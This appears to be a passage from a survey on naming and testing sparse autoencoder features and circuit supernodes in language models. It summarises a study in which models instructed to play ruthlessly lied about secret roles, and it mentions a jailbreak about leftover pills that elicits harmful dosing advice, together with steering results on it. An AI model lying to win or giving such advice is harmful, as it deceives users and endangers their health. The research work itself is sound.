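| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

Both failures in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999, so neither was a borderline match. The toy model had stored some pairs of inputs as opposite ends of one direction, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each such pair. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so each of these features was active for one input and inactive for the other.

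Ablating a silent feature has no effect. But when Bal forced one of these features to a negative value, the silent input's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A description of that feature could therefore be useful for steering even if it is useless for monitoring. An entry should report the results of ablating the feature and of forcing its value separately.

The matching problem can affect a real catalogue whenever somebody copies a label to a feature from a probe or another feature with a similar direction. The first check, which needs no intervention, is whether the feature is ever active on texts about the concept. Bal tried this on a public GPT-2 dictionary with 83 concepts. Even with a lower matching threshold of 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those seven was never active. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this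 happens in real dictionaries.

### Choosing features to test

Intervening on every feature in a large dictionary would take a long time. Guo and colleagues tested a cheaper estimate, which they call attribution:

attribution = average of Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the change that the intervention makes to the activations, and ∇F is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. One backward pass per prompt (the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights) gives the gradient. Multiplying it by Δ then estimates the effect of intervening on any feature. In the example of A and B, the gradient along A is zero if later layers don't use A, even if A predicts refusals well.

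The researchers compared attribution with a linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the output and the feature's activation vary together on ordinary prompts. They used eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic, and one dictionary for each of four models. For small amounts of steering, attribution almost exactly matched the actual effect. The median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, so the probe greatly exaggerated the effects.

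For ablations, attribution predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted zero for any feature active only on earlier tokens. Probes that used all the tokens avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

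The researchers also used attribution to choose up to ten features per task. For every model and task, ablating these features on new prompts had larger effects than ablating features chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient. The attribution estimate is accurate only for moderate changes. At five times a feature's highest recorded activation, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most features. Attribution therefore works well for choosing candidates, but the candidates still need testing at the strength people will use.

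### Correcting for the number of features

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features, none of which has the predicted effect, and accepts any result significant at the 5% level. About 50 will pass by chance. If the researcher publishes only those, each will look like a discovery.

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 features do have the effect and the test detects 80 of them. It also passes 5% of the other 900, which is 45 features. Of the 125 that pass, 36% do not have the effect. This false discovery rate matters more to a catalogue's readers than the 5%, because they see only the features that passed.

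The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the expected share of false positives among accepted features at or below a chosen level, such as 10%. For 1,000 features, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.10 × k/1,000, and accepts the first k features. It accepts 80 features, for example, only if the 80th p-value is at most 0.008. The standard guarantee assumes the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which correlated features may violate. Cho and colleagues applied this procedure to their 208 layers, so their correction doesn't cover claims about individual features.

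The required p-value also determines how many controls a test needs. If a feature's effect is larger than those of all n random controls, its p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.008 takes at least 124 controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses three matched controls per feature, so the lowest p-value this calculation can give is 0.25. A small set of controls can rule out obvious mistakes but can't support a claim about one feature picked from a thousand.

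Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, handles correlated features with "knockoffs", synthetic copies that have the same correlations with the other features as the originals but no information of their own about the answer. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features from a dictionary for Pythia-70M and trained a classifier on the features and their copies together to predict whether film reviews were positive. Each feature's W is the absolute value of its weight minus the absolute value of its copy's weight. A useless feature is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive values are due to chance.

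The method accepted 129 features with W of at least 0.158, at a target rate of 10%. That threshold qualifies only if at most 11 features had W at or below −0.158. The guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the features, and Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for activations that are mostly zero. The test also shows only that the accepted features are associated with sentiment. Enkhbayar calls them genuine computational features, but nobody ablated them, so A from the refusal example could pass this test as easily as B.

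Every attempt counts towards the correction for multiple testing. Trying five intervention strengths on each of 1,000 features and reporting the best result for each means running 5,000 tests, about 250 of which would succeed by chance at the 5% level if there were no real effects. Rewording a prediction or switching to another set of prompts until the test passes creates the same problem.

A catalogue can label each description by how thoroughly it has been tested. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" if it is associated with a concept, "validated" if the association also holds on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only if it then passes intervention tests as well. Most machine-written descriptions in current catalogues would be candidates by this standard. For the few "causal" features, the entry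 should also give the effect tested, the strength of the intervention, the controls and the number of features tried, all of which another researcher would need to repeat the test.

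## Wording the name

Readers of a figure usually see only a feature's name, without the test results or controls. A name like "deception" then looks like a finding, and readers may assume far more than anyone has shown.

### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott described this problem in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He warned AI researchers against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, and so assumes what they still have to prove. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes a similar test, which renames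 STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 to see whether the programmer still admires the system.

This test is easy to run on a catalogue, because every feature already has a neutral name, its identifier. Suppose we cover the name "deception" and look at what the entry contains. Typically, it has some texts that activate the feature and a score for how well a description predicts them. The name could mean any of these:

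- The text mentions lying.
- Somebody in the text is lying.
- The model itself is lying.
- The feature makes the model lie.

Examples from web text can support the first two readings, but a safety researcher who searches for "deception" probably wants one of the last two. "Honesty" is just as ambiguous, since it could refer to a topic, a sincere tone or the truthfulness of the model's own answers.

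Unlike McDermott's main loop, features are named after people have seen examples, so the name starts with some evidence. The wishful step is to go from evidence about the words in a text to a claim about what the model is doing. Like Barez and colleagues, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) requires a matching effect on the output as well as reliable activation on the concept.

### Do "deception" features activate when models lie?

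DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features with names of this kind. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players have hidden loyalties. Each language model received a made-up transcript of five rounds, the role of secret Fascist leader and an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win". In the sixth round, the other players demanded to know which side the model was on. The rules forbade lying, but the incoming president could pardon it. All 38 models lied at least once.

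The researchers then searched a Gemma Scope dictionary for keywords such as "deception" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching features were active when the model lied. Four were inactive in most of the examples: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. When the researchers steered features with similar labels in Llama 3.3 70B, the model still lied in all but a few edge cases.

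The labels may be wrong, as DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect, or they may be fair descriptions of text that readers mistake for descriptions of the model. "I am a Liberal" is a lie only because of a role assigned much earlier in the prompt, and it contains no words about lying, so we have no particular reason to expect a feature for text about betrayal to activate there. The secrecy feature may have activated only because the prompt was full of secret roles. Comparing lies with honest answers to the same prompt would help settle this, but the researchers don't report such a comparison for these features.

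The study is too small to give an error rate for deception labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues call it preliminary, ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and lost some records when a hosting platform closed. They chose the features by keyword and say "most" without giving a rate for each feature. Some of their examples came from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 concealed insider trading, so in those cases Gemma was processing another model's lie rather than producing its own. Still, the result is enough to reject the assumption that a feature named "deception" will work as a lie detector.

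A second experiment shows that a search by name can also miss useful features. The researchers gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and found the features whose average activation differed most between answers that went along with the trade and answers that refused. These features had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data". A search for "deception" would not have found them, though they may partly reflect differences in the prompts' wording.

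### The case for vivid names

Mitchell considers the defence that such terms are "simply shorthand", which experts know not to take literally. She replies that shorthand can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems.

A catalogue needs names because people can't remember or search for a feature called "14971". DeLeeuw and colleagues could find features to test only because someone had labelled them "deception", so the labels were useful as hypotheses even if they failed as descriptions. Cataloguers can also correct a name. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), a language model renames each feature after reading the texts that activate it and all the labels that led to it. The method stores the label that first retrieved the feature as a record of where it came from, and keeps the new name only while the activations and later tests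 support it.

Correcting the catalogue doesn't change the papers and screenshots that already contain the old name. A sensible compromise is to store vivid words as search terms and display a more literal name. A search for "deception" would still find feature 14971, while a figure would show "text about deception".

### Wording rules

| Rule | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an input feature, name the trigger | deception | text about deception | The examples show what is in the text, not what the model is doing |
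| For an output feature, write "say" and the promoted token or topic | applications | say a word about applications | The feature can be active before any such word appears |
| Quote literal tokens | state | the word "state" | Without quotation marks, the name could mean a government or a condition |
| State the scope | words starting with "sta" | words starting with "sta", except "state" | The feature is inactive on "state" |
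| Mark an untested name as provisional | text about deception | text about deception (candidate) | A figure doesn't show which tests the name has passed |
| Keep a fuller description behind the name | 89 words listing date and time tokens | a short name, linked to the full list | A reader needs the pattern first and the details later |
| Never give two units the same name without a qualifier | base64, for three features | base64, mostly letters; base64, mostly digits; base64 that decodes to text | A reader can't otherwise tell which feature a result is about |

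"Say" needs the most care because it claims that the feature has an effect. Patel and colleagues tell their explainer to check which tokens activate the feature. If the tokens are content words, the name is the concept. If they are prepositions, articles or punctuation, and the same thing consistently comes next, the name is "say" followed by that thing. In unclear cases the explainer should leave out "say", since it is the stronger claim. Patel and colleagues also keep "suppress X" separate from "X". Even with these rules, "say" is a guess until someone tests it by ablating the feature.

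In *DECODE*, one feature was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford" but not on "state", and another was active only on "state". Both descriptions were accurate, so an expert noticed the exception only by reading them side by side. It's therefore worth checking a feature's nearest neighbours before deciding how broad its name should be.

Literal names don't require a language model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) names each feature after the five different tokens on which it was most active. After a pass through about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text, 99.0% of the 131,072 features had a name. These names overstate little, but they leave out context, so a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" would be named just "stop".

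Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, build the names into the dictionary. Their training rewards each feature's direction d for being close to some token's embedding w, and the closest token becomes the feature's name. They report the name together with its alignment score:

s = the highest value of cos(d, w) over all tokens in the vocabulary

In GPT-2 Small, 89% to 94% of features in layers 0 to 10 scored above 0.8, but alignment was limited in the last layer examined in Llama-3.1-8B. Displaying the score next to the name would warn readers about a poor fit. But even a high score shows only where the direction points, and the training pushed it there, so the feature may not activate on that token.

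### Eighty-nine words or fourteen

A name that is easy to read usually leaves something out. Parkhamchuk and Payne replaced Delphi's 89-word list of days and time ranges with "temporal information in formal event announcements". They report the new version's length as 14 words, but the quoted phrase has only six.

The long version is better for checking individual tokens, since a reader can look for each one in the list. But it doesn't state the pattern, and it won't fit in a figure. The short version states the pattern, but it doesn't specify whether "next spring" counts or how formal an announcement has to be. It also adds a claim about the type of text, which could be false even if every token in the long list is correct.

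An entry can store both a short label and a longer description. Patel and colleagues ask for a label of one to five words, followed by one or two fragments of detail, for a total of 10 to 35 words. The token list can go below that as evidence. Cataloguers should write the short label last and check it against the longer text, because details are easily lost. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* notes that the short human label for one of its "growing" features missed a subtlety that the automatic description had captured.

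Different features can also end up with the same short name. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that people had named in an earlier study, using an average of 2.98 words per name. There were only 235 different names, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing only a feature's name left as much uncertainty as choosing among about seven equally likely features.

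Some of this repetition is useful, since a search for "plural nouns" should find all 101. The shared words can stay, as long as each name also has a qualifier. The best qualifier is a difference in behaviour, as with the base64 features. If nobody has found one, the layer and index will do, and they also show that the difference is still unknown.

### When annotators disagree

The 722 names in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) came from its researchers, who also showed features to crowdworkers. The crowdworkers often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as "plural nouns". Both names can fit the same examples if all the plural nouns come from political news. What people notice depends on what they are looking for, and the researchers were studying grammar, among other things.

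Measured agreement depends on the task:

| Task | Who | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a given description to new texts | three people and GPT-5-mini | 97.3% |
| Rate the plausibility of a given interpretation from 1 to 5 | two people, 40 features | 92.5% within one point; weighted kappa 0.841 |
| Classify a feature as "equivalent", "shift" or "break" | two people, the same 40 features | 70.0%; kappa 0.576 |

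The top row comes from *C²R* (2026) and the other two from *From Input to Output* (2026). People agree well when they judge someone else's wording, and less well when they choose a category. The 70% figure is based on 40 features, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. None of these figures measures how often two people would independently write the same name. That task is harder and would probably produce less agreement.

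A single explainer can also describe the same feature in different ways. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), an explainer described one Pythia-160M feature five times, each time from a new sample of examples. One description was about sections of academic papers, another about technical questions on forums, and others about formal documents in general. The descriptions' simulation scores ranged from −0.316 to 0.707. Another feature's scores varied almost as widely even though its five descriptions were nearly identical, so the highest-scoring name may have scored well only because of a lucky sample.

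When people propose different names for a feature, it's better to test the names on texts that would distinguish them than to take a majority vote, because a group of crowdworkers could outvote the one person who noticed the grammar. If "plural nouns" is right, the feature should be active on "onions" in a recipe and inactive on "senator" in a news report, while "text about politics" would imply the opposite. If the feature is inactive on both but active on "senators", the right name may be "plural nouns in political text".

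In other disagreements, the entry can keep both names if one describes the input and the other describes the output. If one name is broader, the narrower one is safer until someone has tested the extra cases the broader name covers. If both names fit all the available text equally well, the entry can show the literal tokens and list both names as disputed.

Annotators should also name a feature before they see anyone else's name for it. In *DECODE*, one expert read the explainers' shared suggestion, "missing", before looking at a feature's examples, and then searched the examples for that pattern. The expert found few matches and marked the description as needing revision, so the suggestion did no harm. But someone who starts with a plausible suggestion may stop looking once it fits, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the name is right. An entry should therefore record which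 annotators saw a suggested name first.

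## Grouping and naming the parts of a circuit

Researchers name the parts of a circuit by role, because readers of a circuit diagram want to know what each part contributes to the model's answer, and the name of a single feature seldom makes this clear. Researchers started with attention heads, which are few enough to study one at a time (GPT-2 Small has 144), and now mostly name groups of features.

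### Attention heads named by role

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) explains how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others keep attention away from it, and others output the remaining name. The paper gives the heads seven role names:

| Role name | Where the head acts | What the name asserts |
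|---|---|---|
| Previous token head | "went", just after the first "John" | It copies information about "John" to the next word |
| Duplicate token head | the second "John" | It attends to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction head | the second "John" | It signals the same repetition by another route, using the copy on "went" |
| S-inhibition head | the final "to" | It stops the name movers from attending to "John" (S is the subject) |
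| Name mover head | the final "to" | It attends to "Mary" and makes "Mary" more likely |
| Negative name mover head | the final "to" | It pushes against the name movers |
| Backup name mover head | the final "to" | It takes over if somebody ablates the name movers |

These names make different kinds of claims, so they need different tests. To check "duplicate token", a researcher can compare the head's attention in sentences with and without a repeated name. "S-inhibition" describes an effect on other heads, so ablating an S-inhibition head should make the name movers attend more to "John". "Backup" describes behavior that occurs only in a damaged model, so a researcher can't justify that name by observing the intact one. The researchers speculated that negative name movers help the model hedge, which would limit its loss when it is wrong, but they sensibly kept this guess out of the name.

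The names are also based on prompts of a single format. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the circuit on variants, including prompts that also repeat "Mary". A head that detects repeats can't distinguish the right name from the wrong one in those prompts, so we can't infer what it contributes there from its role in the original circuit alone.

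An automatic labeller may get these names right without examining the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's roles, assigns heads to them and refers to published work. Someone testing a labeller on a famous circuit could renumber the heads first, because a labeller that relies on memory would then give the old numbers.

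### One name for two kinds of head

Before *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), its researchers had used the term "induction head" loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. The paper defines the term by behaviour on repeated sequences. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head on the next "Harry" attends to the earlier "Potter" (prefix matching) and makes "Potter" more likely to come next (copying). The paper also argues, with evidence, that these heads help models learn from context in general, but this claim is not part of the definition.

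This narrow definition is useful because the same mechanism can do different jobs. In the sentence about Mary and John, an induction head on the second "John" attends to "went". The head contributes to the circuit by signalling that "John" has occurred before, rather than by repeating "went", which would not help.

A behavioural definition also lets researchers find induction heads in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scores every head on prefix matching and ablates the top 1% or 3%. It concludes that these heads are essential for learning from a few examples in the prompt, and that they match patterns both exactly and in a "fuzzy" way.

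The name "induction head" may still be too broad. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level heads, which copy single tokens, from concept-level heads, which copy whole words or phrases. The concept-level heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word, and the token-level heads for copying nonsense strings. Ablating the token-level heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A catalogue can keep "induction head" as the general term, but it needs to add "token-level" or "concept-level" to help readers predict what an ablation will do.

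### Grouping features by hand

People who annotate attribution graphs name groups of features, called supernodes, rather than attention heads. In the interface that Hanna and colleagues describe, a person clicks through the graph, pins the important features to a separate panel, then groups and names those that seem to do the same thing. The interface stores the groups in the page's web address, so a program can later extract the members of a group such as "Texas" and intervene on them. Testing a name this way requires the list of members, because each intervention needs a layer, a token position and a feature index.

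People usually find two paths in the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating a graph takes a researcher one to two hours, so 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year. Three groups of researchers have automated this work, each using different evidence to decide which features belong together.

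### Grouping by effect

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by their causes and effects on a set of prompts. They use MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of dictionary features, and keep a neuron if it contributes at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five next tokens. On each prompt, every neuron gets an attribution profile with two parts:

input attribution for token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

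output contribution to candidate j = f · ∂yⱼ/∂f

Here f is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, and yⱼ is the score of candidate output token j. The profile estimates which words in the prompt activated the neuron and which answers' scores the neuron raised or lowered.

Such profiles can show influences that the usual evidence misses. Beyond the first three layers, the eight tokens before a neuron's strongest activations were increasingly not enough to explain them. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was active at an earlier position more than half the time. A reader would learn little about such a neuron from a list of the tokens it directly promotes.

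To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG measures the cosine similarity a of their input attributions and c of their output contributions. It replaces negative values with zero and combines the two:

similarity = 2ac/(a + c)

Suppose two neurons both depend on "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, with a = 0.9 and c = −0.8. The formula gives them a similarity of 0, while a plain average would give 0.05. If c were 0.1, the formula would give 0.18 and the average 0.5. Two neurons therefore need both similar inputs and similar effects to score highly. ADAG averages these values over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into groups using spectral clustering, a standard method.

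With 64 groups on prompts about state capitals, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for a simpler clustering method. But the groups' silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are well separated, was only 0.19. The researchers chose the number 64 by hand, and another number would give different groups and therefore different names.

A language model then writes two descriptions of each group, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. A second model gives each description a simulation score, predicting the profiles instead of the activations. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt:

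| Group | Inputs, language model | Inputs, expert | Outputs, language model | Outputs, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
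| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The language model matched the expert on inputs and did clearly better on outputs, but each of its scores is the highest from 20 attempts, which favours it. On inputs, the expert did better for all three "say" groups. The comparison tests only the descriptions, because people had already grouped the neurons.

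In the full run, ADAG formed the groups itself. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the group ADAG labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this probability to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Both results fit the groups' names, but ablating most other groups had little effect.

The names worked less well on a harder case. In one known jailbreak, a user in a hurry asks about five leftover pills, and the model sometimes advises taking them all. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on over 150 variants of this prompt and then steered the groups it found. Without steering, 28% of 50 answers contained harmful advice.

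| Group name | Harmful answers with the group set to zero | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing "pills safety redirect" makes the model far less safe, as the name suggests. "Medication safety deflection" sounds similar, but removing it eliminated harmful advice. Across the prompt variants, the model gave fewer harmful answers when this group contributed more (a correlation of −0.57), so the correlation alone would have wrongly suggested that the group makes the model safer. Perhaps "deflection" was supposed to mean turning away from safety, in which case the name is only ambiguous. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful answers, which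 is hard to reconcile with any reading of its name. The paper's text also calls the "urgent medication reminders" group "medical pronouns" and suggests that it handles instruction-following in general.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five activating texts and its promoted tokens, and then sorts the descriptions into groups. It also sees the prompt and the model's top three predictions. The sorting has three phases:

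1. The language model reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes supernodes and names them.
2. It reads the remaining features in batches of 50. Each goes into an existing supernode or stays ungrouped, and new supernodes should be rare.
3. It reviews the whole set, merges equivalent supernodes, renames unclear ones, moves misplaced features and drops anything irrelevant.

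Under the instructions, a feature's relevance depends on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, features for neighbouring southern states can share a supernode, but "Texas" keeps its own because the answer depends on it. Features for grammar or punctuation normally stay ungrouped. The word "capital" also activates a feature for capital in the economic sense. If several such features form their own groups, the final phase merges those groups into one called "capital (general)" and leaves the supernode for capital cities unchanged.

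Annotating a heavily pruned graph costs about $0.05, and a lightly pruned one about $0.60. At the lower price, 1,000 graphs cost $50, so it is practical to search for interesting graphs as well as to explain known ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, then read the ten it selected and found two interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Several supernodes were about rivers, although the text never mentions water, and the model's continuation later named a river. The researchers take this as a possible sign of planning, which a graph alone can't confirm.

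They tested the method on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. It found a supernode for the state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained a suitable feature that the method failed to group. In the third, the graph contained no suitable feature. Setting these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it.

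Patel and colleagues also used two tests to compare their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model reads a description of a supernode and picks its member from ten feature descriptions. In the other, the model reads the description and picks the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode's members.

| Supernodes | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
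|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The large advantage in the middle column probably overstates the method's quality. The automatic supernodes group features whose descriptions sound alike, and the test then measures whether a member's description sounds like the rest. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their position in the graph. The wrong options also come from features that the method left out, so the test becomes easier as the method collects more of the relevant ones. The text column depends less on how the descriptions are worded, and the two approaches score about equally there.

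Supernodes can also score well when their names are uninformative. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 supernodes, only 12 of which had names describing an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named for surface tokens, such as "plus sign", and 29% for producing a number. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% and 70% on the two tests. The groups were coherent, but a reader would learn almost nothing from them about how the model adds.

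The method probably misses these paths because it doesn't use each feature's layer, token position or links to other features. The features for "digit 5" in the first number, the second number and the running total can have nearly identical descriptions, so the method has little basis for separating them.

### Grouping by response to new prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use a language model only to write test prompts, called probes. Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name. The language model extracts the main concepts from the Dallas prompt and writes four or five probes, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature is most active on these probes, how consistent that location is and how widely the activation spreads.

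The rules divide tokens into function words, such as "is" and "the", and content words. They run in the order of the table, and the first that fits decides the role:

| Role | Rule, in outline | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | The activation peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes | that word, as in "Texas" |
| Say-X | It peaks on function words, in layer 7 or later | "say" and the content word that follows or precedes the peak |
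| Relationship | It spreads over much of the text | "(capital) related", from its strongest content word |
| Concept | It peaks on several content words, or the feature is in an early layer | its strongest content word |

The probes help identify feature 74108, in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B's cross-layer dictionary, as a "say capital" feature. On the original prompt it is active only on "is", at a strength of 3.6, which by itself would suggest a detector for that word. But the feature doesn't respond to "is" in the probe "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", while it reaches 26.3 on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin". In another probe, which ends "a state is the capital city", it reaches 29.9 on "is" and about 63 on "the". Because the peaks fall on function words and the layer is late enough, the rules assign the feature the say-X role. The name comes from "capital", a content word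 within seven tokens after the strongest peak, "the".

This name is much better than "is", though perhaps a little too narrow. In the probe about Texas, the word after the peak is "Austin", a capital city rather than the word "capital". "Say a capital" would cover that case too, and checking the promoted tokens would help choose between the two names.

Birardi and Paulo placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the whole Dallas graph into eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these groups. A human-made version on Neuronpedia, with 21 features in five supernodes, is easier to read but covers only 30% of the influence.

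The four roles are a convenient simplification. When Birardi and Paulo ran clustering algorithms on about 8,000 features, the algorithms selected between 8 and 13 groups, and the dictionary role seemed to combine two populations. Few features depend on the exact thresholds for their role, since moving a threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

### Swapping one answer for another

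Birardi and Paulo tested whether their names predict what the groups do. To change the Dallas answer from Austin to Sacramento, for example, they suppress the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and add the matching groups from a prompt about a Californian city. A swap succeeds if the new answer appears in the model's next ten tokens. They tried all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, along with three other tasks:

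| Task | Pairs | Named groups, best setting | Named groups, fixed setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

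The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the named groups, and the sets of influential features had the same total influence in the graph as those groups. Neither control redirected many answers, so the names capture information about the features beyond their layer and influence.

The 72.8% success rate needs some care, because it allows a different setting for every pair. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo kept the best of the seven possible combinations of city, state and capital swaps, and also searched for a strength that worked. The controls had the same search over strengths, but only three random sets and one influential set per pair. Swapping all three groups at a fixed strength succeeded 31.4% of the time. Swapping the state and capital groups for every pair gave 43.6%, which is a better guide for someone who has to choose a setting in advance.

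The control figure is uncertain too. The paper reports a 0.7% success rate for the best of three random sets at several strengths, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.6% it reports for individual random sets at the fixed strength. The gap would still be large at 4.6%.

The painting task gives little support for the names. The control with influential features covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, the named groups succeeded for 16.1% and the control for 7.1%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). Painters' first names, such as Claude, have many meanings unrelated to art. In this task, 17% of the graph's nodes were also error nodes, so the method captured less of the computation.

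Birardi and Paulo compared their own Dallas groups with those in the human-made Dallas graph by trying to redirect each of the other 49 states' prompts to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with their own groups and 38 with the human ones. When they shuffled the names on the human groups, they succeeded for none, even though they tried the same seven combinations and ran the same search over strengths, so the number of attempts can't explain the success by itself. Using the 100 most influential features, without names, they succeeded for 6.

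A difference of two states is too small to show that the automatic groups are better. The human groups worked with far fewer amplified features, an average of 4 per swap against 96.5 for the automatic groups. In every condition, the features to suppress came from automatic groups, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

Removing the old answer is much weaker evidence than producing the new one. Random features removed the original capital in 83.4% of attempts, nearly as often as the named groups did (92.8%), and in the other three tasks they removed the original answer more often than the named groups did. Almost any large set of features could therefore pass a test that consists only of ablating "Texas" and checking whether "Austin" disappears.

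Failed swaps can help researchers choose a better name for a group. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas that isn't the capital. The group named "Kansas" may therefore represent places in Kansas. When the researchers tried to turn a question about the founder of Microsoft into one about Oculus, the model output "Rift", an Oculus product. They concluded that the groups named after companies mainly represent products.

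The swaps also show that groups named after words in the question differ from those named after the answer. Swapping the city group alone redirected 8.3% of answers, and adding it to the state and capital groups lowered success from 43.6% to about 31%. The "Dallas" group mostly reflects what the model has read, so amplifying another city seems to interfere with the answer. Readers can't see this difference if a group's label is only a place name.

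### Names that belong to one graph

A supernode's name can fit one prompt without describing what its features do in general. Birardi and Paulo found 15 features that were labelled "say Austin" in the Dallas graph and "say Sacramento" in a matching graph for Oakland. These features probably help to produce the capital of any state, and the rules named them after the answer in each prompt. Across pairs of state graphs, 76.6% of shared features kept the same supernode, 16.2% changed in this way, and 7.3% moved to an unrelated supernode. In the book task, 39.7% moved to an unrelated supernode, possibly because the rules handle literary names badly.

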